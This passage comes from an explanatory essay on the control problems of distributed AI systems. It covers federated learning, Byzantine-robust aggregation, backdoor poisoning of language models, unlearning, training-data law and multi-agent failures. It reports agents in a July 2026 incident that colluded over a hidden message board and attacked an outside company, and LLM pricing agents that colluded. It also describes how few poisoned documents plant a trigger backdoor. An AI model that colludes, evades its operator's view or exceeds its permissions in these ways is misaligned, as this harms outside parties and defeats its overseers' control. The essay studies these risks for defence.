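2. **Train locally.** Participant $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples, often going through them several times, and obtains new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$.
3. **Return.** Each participant sends back its parameters, or the change in them. The examples stay where they are.
4. **Average.** The server sets $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k_{t+1}$, where $n$ is the number of examples that the round's participants hold between them.

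If three clients with 600, 300 and 100 bookings return the values 2, 4 and 10 for one parameter, the new value is the weighted average, 3.4. Because participants do more work between exchanges, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a method that exchanges gradients after every step. Starting everyone from the same model matters. When they averaged two digit-recognition models, the result was better than either model if both had started from the same parameters, but bad if they had started from different random ones.

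The operator of such a system can't open the example that taught the filter a wrong rule, or check whether a client labelled its bookings correctly. The operator also has limited influence over which data each round uses. Phones generally take part only while they are charging and on free wi-fi, and as McMahan and colleagues point out, speakers of American and British English plug theirs in at different times. On the workstation, the operator could read every example and fix their order, so distribution does cause this loss of control. However, many owners would never have uploaded their messages or bookings to a central store, so the realistic alternative to federated learning is a model that learns nothing from their data.

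### Adding up updates that the server can't read

An update can reveal a user's examples even if the examples never leave the phone. Some language models have a parameter for each word that changes only when the user types that word, so an update shows which words the user typed. The server doesn't need individual updates, though, because averaging requires only their sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) described secure aggregation, a method that gives the server only this sum.

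Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. In this example, all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 121 becomes 21 and −43 becomes 57. Clients A and B agree on 30, A and C on 12, and B and C on 40.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +30, +12 | 47 |
| B | 7 | −30, +40 | 17 |
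| C | 9 | −12, −40 | 57 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 121, which becomes 21 |

The masks cancel in the sum, and each number that the server receives looks random.

If C's message never arrives, the server has $47 + 17 = 64$, which still includes 52 from masks that C's message would have cancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each participant split its secrets into shares and send them, encrypted, to the others, so that enough of the others can rebuild the masks of anyone who drops out. But if C's message was only late and arrived after the server had rebuilt C's masks, the server could read C's update. To prevent this, each participant adds a second mask of its own, and the others help the server remove only one of the two kinds of mask for any given participant.

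The protocol still works if up to a third of the participants drop out. The extra bandwidth needed for secrecy is fairly modest. With about 1,000 users and a million parameters, each user sends 1.73 times as much data as without protection, and with about 16,000 users and 17 million parameters, 1.98 times as much.

### One bad update in ten

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything in place of a correct update. Under the definition in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), such workers also have access to what every other worker has sent and can coordinate. They don't have to be malicious, since a stalled process, badly distributed data or a damaged chip can have the same effect.

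Suppose ten workers each send one number, and the correct update is 1. Nine send 1 and the tenth sends −19. The median is still 1, but the mean is $(9 - 19)/10 = -1$, so one worker has reversed the direction of training.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that the weakness is general. Suppose the server combines updates as $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, where $V_i$ is worker $i$'s update and the weights $\lambda_i$ are not zero. A last worker who wants the result to be $U$ can send

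$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}U - \sum_{i<n} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}V_i.$$

With ten equal weights and $U = -1$, this gives $-10 - 9 = -19$. No choice of fixed weights helps, so a server needs a nonlinear rule to tolerate even one Byzantine worker.

One such rule picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding workers can defeat it. Suppose five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the colluders send −65 and −10. The server would never pick −65, but that update moves the mean of all seven to exactly −10. Because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances, the server picks the second colluder's update of −10.

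Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. If up to $f$ of the $n$ workers may be Byzantine, the server:

1. computes the squared distance between every pair of updates,
2. scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours,
3. uses the update with the lowest score.

In the example, $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, so each score covers three neighbours. Every honest update scores 0.14 or less, while the update of −10 scores about 356. Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so it can tolerate three Byzantine workers out of ten. It compares every pair of updates, so doubling the number of workers roughly quadruples the work.

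The proof that Krum works assumes that honest workers draw their examples from the same source and that their updates don't vary too much. An operator who distributes the data within one cluster can arrange this, but in federated learning each participant's data reflect its own habits. *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) identifies the resulting difficulty of telling whether an update deviates because the sender is faulty or because its data are different. If eight clients send 1 and two send −3, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.2. The median is the better choice if the two are sabotaging the filter, but if they are honest firms whose employees travel differently, using the median discards their updates and the filter will keep misclassifying their bookings.

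### Filtering hidden updates

Robust rules like Krum compare individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. In the masking example, if client C had sent an absurd update of 90 instead of 9, the server would have received 38 instead of 57, and neither number looks suspicious. The operator would find out only when the sum came to 2 instead of 21, and wouldn't know which client had caused the error. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020) set out the conflict between robust rules and secure aggregation and proposed a scheme called BREA to resolve it.

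*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) describes a simple compromise in which the server sorts clients into groups, uses secure aggregation within each group, and filters the groups' totals. With 100 clients in ten groups of ten, three bad clients can spoil three groups, and the server then discards 27 honest updates along with the three bad ones. A total of ten updates also hides each client's update less well than a total of 100.

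Another approach computes the distances without revealing the updates. BREA does this for Krum by having participants work on secret shares of one another's updates. *PriRoAgg* (2024) argues that private versions of such rules still leak the distances between updates. According to *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (2024), other combined schemes either weaken privacy by clustering participants or require two separate coordinators.

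Newer systems offer more but need different kinds of trust:

- In the system that Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) present in *Armadillo*, each client proves that its update is within an agreed size limit without revealing the update. This takes three rounds of messages, whereas the best earlier system took 9 to 13 with 1,000 clients. The client does about 1.6 times as much computation. The proof covers only size, so if the limit were 2, the saboteur in the ten-worker example could send −2 and pull the mean down to 0.7. That is much better than −1, but still wrong by 30%. The server also has to follow the protocol.
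- Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, run Krum and similar rules on encrypted updates. Clients multiply their updates by a shared secret number, so the servers can compare the results without knowing the true values. Updates stay private if at least one of the servers is honest. By the developers' own measurements, it is up to 100 times faster than one earlier system and 10 times faster than another.
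- *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has the server publish cryptographic proofs that it compared, excluded and averaged updates as it promised. This gives outsiders a check on the operator, who has to generate the proofs.

Privacy and filtering therefore no longer conflict in principle, and the operator can have a good deal of both by using more computation, accepting a weaker filter, or involving more organisations. Involving more organisations is awkward for an operator who wants control, because a second server adds to the system's security only if somebody else controls it. Ma and colleagues note that companies have consistently used a single server, since isolating several servers inside one firm is rarely realistic and outside servers bring extra engineering and risk.

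### Poisoned documents

An operator that trains a language model on the public web can read any of the documents but can't check them all. Anyone can attempt data poisoning, which means publishing pages designed to corrupt a model that trains on them. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more.

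Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish only when the input contained a particular trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. When the team fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, even with 100 times as much clean data.

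A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. Differential privacy offers some protection in theory because it limits each record's effect, but the limit weakens quickly for groups of records. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per document, ten documents can make any outcome at most $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, times as likely. For 250 documents the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, which is too large to provide any practical protection.

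The result has a narrow scope. Making a model produce gibberish is a simple goal, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined this for a different kind of poison, text planted in public discussions to make a model favour one of two named things. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured one 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After training to follow instructions, the difference fell to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect. The pattern is encouraging, though these models are small. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to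 poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on the model's size, so a single document count is unlikely to hold for every attack and model.

The risk of poisoning depends on how many strangers supply the data, and a model trained on the same documents on one machine would have the same backdoor. Distribution makes an attack harder to investigate when the documents stay with their owners. The operator of a web crawler can search its collection for a suspicious phrase after an attack, while the operator of a federated system would have to ask every participant to search theirs.

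### Taking data back

Suppose a client leaves the assistant's operator and asks it to delete all the client's data. The operator can easily remove the client's travel policy from the document index, and the next search won't find it. Removing the client's bookings from the safety filter is much harder, because deleting the file they came from doesn't change the filter's parameters.

Deleting a training example from disk does not remove its effect on the model. For example, a parameter might start at 0 and move halfway to the value of each training example. The examples 8, 4 and 6 take it to 4, then 4, then 5. Without the 8, it would have gone to 2 and then to 4. So after the operator deletes the 8, the parameter is still 5 when it should be 4. This rule is simple enough that the operator could calculate the difference and subtract it, but in a neural network every later step depends in a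 complicated way on all the earlier ones. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that nobody has an efficient way to measure what one example contributed. Training also involves random choices, and programs that run in parallel may finish in a different order each time.

Bourtoule and colleagues set a strict standard for unlearning. The procedure must produce models with exactly the same probabilities as training that never included the deleted data. Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard, since it makes each record's contribution small but not zero. Retraining from scratch does meet it, at the cost of a whole training run. Their cheaper method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), works as follows:

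1. Divide the data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each.
2. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save the model before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, let the models vote.
4. To delete a record, find its shard, go back to the model saved before its slice, and retrain from there without it.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining at most 5% of the system. But 40 deletions at random touch, on average,

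$$20\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{40}\right) \approx 17.4$$

shards, so the operator has to retrain 87% of the system if it handles them together. If it retrained a whole shard after every request, the 40 requests would cost as much as two full training runs. Waiting is cheaper, but it leaves the withdrawn data in use for longer. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard.

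The tests used 20 shards of 50 slices each. The method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from models already trained on other images reduced that drop to about two points.

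An operator who can guess which data owners will withdraw can group their records. If the assistant's operator gives each client its own shard, a client's departure affects only that shard, so dividing the model makes this kind of control easier. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies the method to image classifiers that must forget an entire category. Having the shards' models vote suits a filter that answers "allow" or "block", but is less suited to other tasks. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) therefore presents new ways of combining the models for systems that estimate totals or generate data.

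That study calls SISA and full retraining exact methods, whereas approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model to behave as if it had not been trained on the data. Approximate methods suit large language models, which are too expensive to retrain after every request, but the operator then has to judge from the model's behaviour whether the data's influence has gone. The poisoning experiments give some idea of how reliable that judgement is. Souly and colleagues continued to train backdoored models on clean text and found that the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In the propaganda experiments, further training removed most but not all of the effect from larger models. Neither study tested methods for removing the influence of particular records, and a method designed for that might do better. But the researchers could measure what remained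 only because they knew what they had planted. An operator who tests for a client's bookings with the wrong questions could easily and wrongly conclude that they have gone.

Distribution makes it harder to withdraw data mainly because the data is held in more places. The operator's logs, backups and index each hold traces of a booking, and the travel company has its own copies. Withdrawal is harder still in federated learning with secure aggregation, because the server never had access to the client's examples or individual updates. Protecting the client's privacy in this way leaves the server with no record of what to subtract if the client later asks to leave.

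### Deciding what data may be used for

Owners who don't mind others reading their data may still object to a company training on it. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to keep away from some or all of its pages. The file doesn't block crawlers, so it works only if whoever runs them respects it, and it doesn't cover copies of the pages on other sites. European law gives some such requests more force. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right.

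In the United States the question usually turns on fair use, an exception to copyright that weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. No US court had settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission as of 5 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The main decisions point in different directions:

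| Case | Decision |
|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Training a language model on books was fair use, but the judge did not excuse copies that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites |
| Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025 | Meta won against thirteen authors who had offered too little evidence of harm to their market; the judge added that such copying will often be illegal |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence, September 2026 | Training a legal search tool on editors' summaries of court decisions was not fair use |

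Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for \$1.5 billion, or about \$3,000 per work before fees and costs. The court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers conduct up to 25 August 2025 and does not cover what Anthropic's models produce. OpenAI asked a New York court in September 2026 to rule that its training is fair use, and that case is still pending.

The ROSS decision is the first from a federal appeals court, but it may not apply to language models. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that ROSS's tool returned existing passages from court opinions and competed directly with the service whose summaries it had learned from. The court expressly distinguished it from systems that generate new text. The court's reasoning about licences could still matter a great deal, because it counted harm to a developing market for licensing training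 data, whereas both California judges had refused to count such lost licence fees. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that evidence about licences may decide a case only if the court first finds that the training did not use the work for a sufficiently new purpose.

Licences give an operator more certainty, but their terms differ between owners. One client might let the assistant's operator use its bookings to answer questions from that client's employees but not to train a filter for other clients, while another might allow both. The operator has to record which terms apply to each booking and keep that record attached as the data move between the index, the logs and the training set. On one workstation, the record might be a single column in a table, but in the full service every component that copies a booking also has to copy its terms.

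Data-protection law also gives the employees rights that a licence from the client can't simply remove. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and Bourtoule and colleagues point to similar provisions in California and Canada. The regulation's text doesn't mention trained models, so regulators have to judge whether a particular model still contains personal data. That depends partly on what someone can extract from the model, which may change as extraction methods improve.

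The operator may also have to act long before it can know whether its decisions were lawful. After Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, ROSS obtained material based on the summaries through another company, and Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that by the time of the appeal ruling six years later, ROSS was no longer operating and the courts had yet to decide what it owed.

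## Other agents, inside and outside the operator's reach

A client that withdraws its bookings changes the data the assistant can learn from. The travel company's booking agent can change what happens to a request while the assistant is still handling it. The operator can't correct this agent or rely on earlier tests of it. Two premises of the argument therefore apply to agents at once: tests of the parts don't establish how the whole will behave, and some of the parts belong to others.

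*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another. Engineers designed the link through which the assistant and the booking agent exchange messages, but shared storage can create a link that nobody designed. Suppose ten copies of the assistant's model keep notes on airlines in one folder. The folder links all 45 pairs of copies without any messages between them. One copy wrongly notes that an airline has stopped flying to Lisbon. The other nine read the note and stop offering that airline, and one of them repeats the claim in a summary, which then looks like a second source.

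An operator can search for links between agents by listing everything each agent can read and write to. Agent A can affect agent B if A can write to anything that B can read. On a workstation, the lists might cover one disk. In a distributed service, they include calendars, logs, document stores and other companies' systems, and the operator can't complete the list for an agent that somebody else runs.

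### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | What an operator can see | What an operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Every message and action that it chooses to record | Any agent's instructions, permissions or model, and the channels between agents |
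| Several organisations share rules | Its own agents, and whatever the rules oblige the others to disclose | Its own agents; the shared rules only with the others' consent or through whoever runs the platform |
| No common authority exists | Its own agents and the messages they receive, often without knowing who sent them | Its own agents, including which outsiders they may deal with |

The assistant has links in all three tiers. The operator governs its own model copies, and a contract covers the booking agent. If the booking agent reads public web pages to compare hotels, it may read text that an unknown party wrote to influence agents. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

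A system can also move to a different tier without the operator noticing. The assistant's chat window was built for employees, but an employee might have a personal agent type the question. The system then includes an agent that the operator doesn't govern, even though the operator's software hasn't changed.

### Shared goals and separate goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals don't reach an outcome that would suit them better. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a way that harms someone else.

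A booking agent that reads "by noon" in the wrong time zone is miscoordinating with the assistant, since both are trying to get the employee to Lisbon on time. The usual remedy is to replace free text with a form that includes a time zone field, and to have the receiving agent stop and ask if that field is empty. Reid and colleagues consider such forms among the most useful controls, but warn that two organisations' agents can still interpret the same field differently.

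Better communication doesn't resolve a conflict. Suppose two companies each use an agent to book a seat on the same flight, for a trip worth 10 to each. An agent can also hold spare seats in case plans change. The spares are worth 3 to its company, but the airline's pricing program counts them as demand and raises the fare by 2 for both. The table gives the value to company A, then to company B.

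| | B's agent holds one seat | B's agent holds spares |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent holds one seat** | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| **A's agent holds spares** | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

Company A gains 1 if its agent holds spares, whatever company B's agent does, and the same is true for B. Two agents that serve their owners exactly will therefore both hold spares, and each company will get 9 instead of the 10 it would get if neither agent held them. This happens without either agent making a mistake or disobeying an instruction.

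Full control of one agent doesn't help its owner either. If company A orders its agent to give up the spares while B's agent keeps them, A falls from 9 to 8. A single owner of both agents would compare the totals of 20, 19 and 18 and forbid spares. Under shared rules, a charge of 2 for holding spares would be enough, because it turns the gain of 1 into a loss of 1. Nobody would then hold spares or pay the charge. Without shared rules, the companies depend on the airline to introduce the charge. The result would be the same if both agents ran on one computer, as long as they had separate owners.

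Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. With neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it. People have sometimes avoided this outcome in real commons through monitoring, quotas and penalties, but somebody needs the authority to impose these measures.

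### Agents that set prices

In markets, the restraint that would help the two travelling companies can harm everyone else. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at a high price and 6 a day at a low one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 14 on the first day, but the rival then matches the cut and both earn 6 a day. The undercutter gains 4 once and loses 4 on every later day, so by the third day it has earned less in total than if it had kept its price high. Two agents that plan further ahead than that can both keep their prices high without exchanging a message, and their customers pay more as a result.

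Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products in a simulated market for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent set its price after receiving recent prices, its own recent sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Sellers that each chose the best response to the other's price would charge about 1.47 times their unit cost, while a single owner of both products would charge about 1.93 times.

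The agents' prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed profitability than when the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Either instruction would look innocent to an operator, so checking each agent's instructions is a poor way to predict the market price.

A simulated market with two sellers and an old model doesn't show how often this happens in real shops. Some evidence comes from real markets, but it involves other kinds of software. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

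A seller may fail to control this problem because it can't easily detect it. It can read everything its agent writes and find no agreement with a competitor, and since its profits are up, it has little reason to look further. The marketplace can compare all the sellers' prices and suspend sellers whose prices move together suspiciously. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, and they want shared rules that make sellers hand over their agents' records, because few would volunteer them.

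### Failures among agents with one operator

Conflicts of ownership disappear when one operator runs every agent, so any remaining trouble comes from dividing the work. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an early version of the study:

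| Category | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The instructions leave an agent's role unclear | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | One agent has information that another needs and doesn't pass it on | 36.94% |
| Verification | No agent checks the result properly | 21.30% |

The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* includes a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces, or records of the systems' runs. The team built its failure categories from 150 of these traces. Annotators applied the categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

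Only the middle category clearly depends on having several agents. Unclear instructions and missing checks can also spoil the work of a single agent, so a little over a third of the failures can clearly be attributed to the links between agents. These figures are shares of failures and don't measure the chance that a team fails.

Agents fail to catch one another's errors partly because they tend to make the same ones. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Reid and colleagues also cite Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

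*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors spread through a team in much the same way as epidemiologists model infections. If $\beta$ is the rate at which an error passes along a link, $\delta$ the rate at which an agent recovers from one, and $A$ the table of which agents are linked, then an error grows at first when

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where $\rho(A)$, the largest eigenvalue of the table, measures how strongly the links reinforce one another. For two linked agents, $\rho(A) = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.15$, errors shrink by 5% a round. For a coordinator with four workers, $\rho(A) = 2$, and the same rates make errors grow by 5% a round. An engineer who tested each worker with the coordinator separately would see errors die out every time, and would then see them spread in the full team.

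An engineer who has measured the rates can still predict the growth, as with the two booksellers' pricing programs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents case studies in which teams of agents estimated probabilities. One team dropped a correct minority view after the agents criticised each other's answers, and another reached a confident estimate because later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any evidence. The paper suggests that engineers may also be able to predict from a team's design which of these failures it is most prone to. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers categories that could help operators detect failures early, but it examined only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same warning signs appear in successful ones.

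### One agent or a team

Unlike these studies of failure, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams of agents with single agents that have the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. It covers 260 configurations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and reviews it. In a decentralised team, agents debate one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its other agents also communicate directly.

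| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Work at a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

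Using a team changed performance by −0.3% on average across all tasks and team structures, but this average is a poor guide to any particular task. Financial questions divided well because one agent could study company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, one agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting it. A centralised team split these steps among three agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately, and spent much of its budget on messages.

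Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produced during a run. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised teams. Failure rates differed much less, at 63.0% of tasks for independent teams and 53.4% for single agents, a ratio of about 1.2. Once the researchers accounted for their other measurements, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on success.

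Their results also appear to disagree with *From Spark to Fire*, in which errors spread quickly through teams with a central hub. The results probably differ because a hub that checks what it receives stops errors from reaching the final answer, while one that only passes messages on spreads errors to the whole team. The hybrid teams, which had the most channels, had coordination failures such as misread messages 12.4% of the time, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

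An operator can predict some of this. Kim and colleagues' formula picked the best structure in 87% of the configurations they had held back for testing, though it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The most reliable pattern was that teams help less when a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above roughly 45%, adding agents tended to reduce performance.

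### What stronger models have changed

The newest models in that study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns rose steeply with the number of agents $n$,

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724},$$

which gives about 157 turns for ten agents, whereas a single agent took 7.2 on average. They concluded that beyond three or four agents, each one has too little of the budget left to reason well.

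Later results have made that limit outdated as general advice. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. Budget probably explains part of the difference. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens for each attempt, so ten agents would have had 480 each, whereas a company with a valuable problem can give every agent far more. In the Microsoft and Berkeley results, teams beat single agents that had ample time, which also weakens the idea that a team can add nothing to a strong single agent.

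The finding about tasks that can't be divided seems more likely to last. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI expects large gains only where agents can work on parts of a task without sharing much context, although it believes most economically important tasks are of this kind.

The trend in misunderstandings between agents is less clear. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues argued that teams need good organisation as well as better models. But the shares of failures they reported come from agents of 2025 or earlier. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, which should reduce miscoordination, so those shares are probably a poor guide to the newest teams. This training would not remove a conflict between owners, and it may make unwanted cooperation between agents more likely.

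### The July 2026 incident

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, suggests that this has already happened. It reports that most of the company's agents are supposed to run separately during training and testing, but that from May 2026 some of them left messages for one another in an internal service they all used. OpenAI believes the habit generalised from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

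In July, agents taking a very difficult cybersecurity test used such a message board to share discoveries and divide up work, and some began to look for answers on other companies' systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

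The messages changed what individual agents did. One agent recognised that it shouldn't act against an outside company and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Testing one agent alone could have measured its willingness to cheat, but not how it would respond to hundreds of others already cheating.

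OpenAI governed all these agents, so it had all the authority that the first tier allows, but it lacked a clear view of what they were doing. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was. They rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the messages, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. Hugging Face was in a worse position because it had no authority over the agents and could change only its own systems.

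The incident is strong evidence that shared storage can connect agents that engineers meant to keep apart, but weaker evidence that nobody could have controlled them. OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses for customers, and in later tests, its normal ChatGPT set-up made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made with hindsight, but they suggest that the operator could have had much more control than it did.

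### How common linked agents are

Few companies run anything like OpenAI's experiments. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Companies often had several agents but had not connected them. Where a service did use more than one, a router typically handed the whole request to a specialist agent, so only one was active at a time. Agents in this arrangement have little chance to misunderstand each other and cannot debate, so these firms have mostly avoided the risk seen in large teams of agents.

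The finding covers only planned coordination in a selection of firms at one moment, and Reid and colleagues don't present it as a forecast. They also report from the same consultations that agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and that coding tools already start teams of worker agents by themselves. A firm may therefore have a multi-agent system without having planned one.

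Tiberio Caetano, Gradient's chief scientist, told the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that "a collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents". The assistant's operator can reduce the problem inside its own service by giving each model copy a separate folder and passing requests in only one direction. It has less influence over connections from outside agents. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents are starting to use companies' services, and an operator may have no reliable way to tell an agent from a person who types quickly.

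## Stopping and correcting a system that runs in many places

An operator who can't tell outside agents from people can still switch off its own service. On the workstation, cutting the power stops every part of the assistant at once. In the distributed version, a stop order reaches the model pools, the index and the tool servers at slightly different times, and may never reach the booking agent or anything that agent has started. This is the argument's fifth premise, and how much it matters depends on what the operator is trying to do.

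| Intervention | In a single program | In a collection |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause:** stop the work but keep it ready to resume | The operating system suspends the program and keeps its memory | Every component has to stop and keep the messages on their way to it, while outside deadlines continue to run |
| **Halt:** end the work for good | Cut the power and don't restart the program | Stop every component, cancel queued and scheduled work, and confirm that nothing will restart it |
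| **Revoke access:** take away data or tools | Change one list of permissions | Every server that accepts the permission has to learn of the change |
| **Roll back:** return to an earlier version | Restore one saved copy | Restore versions that work with one another and with the messages still arriving |
| **Undo effects:** reverse what the system did in the world | Ask the airline or the bank | Find out which components acted, then ask the airline or the bank |

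A single program's greatest advantage over a distributed system is that it is easier to halt and roll back. Its effects are not much easier to undo, because cutting the power doesn't cancel a ticket or unsend an email.

The order in which an operator stops the programs also matters. If the safety filter stops first and the payment server treats a missing response as approval, payments go through unchecked until the server stops too. An operator should therefore stop the tool servers first, since they spend money and send messages.

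### Idle agents and messages in transit

To halt the assistant cleanly, the operator might stop accepting new requests and then ask each agent whether it is busy. Agent A reports that it is idle. Agent B then sends A a message, finishes its own work and reports that it is idle too. Both reports are true when made, but A starts working again when the message arrives.

Finding out whether all the work has ended is called termination detection. Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solved the problem for work that begins at one machine and spreads as machines hand tasks to one another. In their scheme, the receiver of every message must eventually return a signal to the sender. Each machine counts the signals it owes and the signals it awaits, and follows two rules:

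1. It keeps at least one owed signal back while it has tasks to hand out or awaits signals from others.
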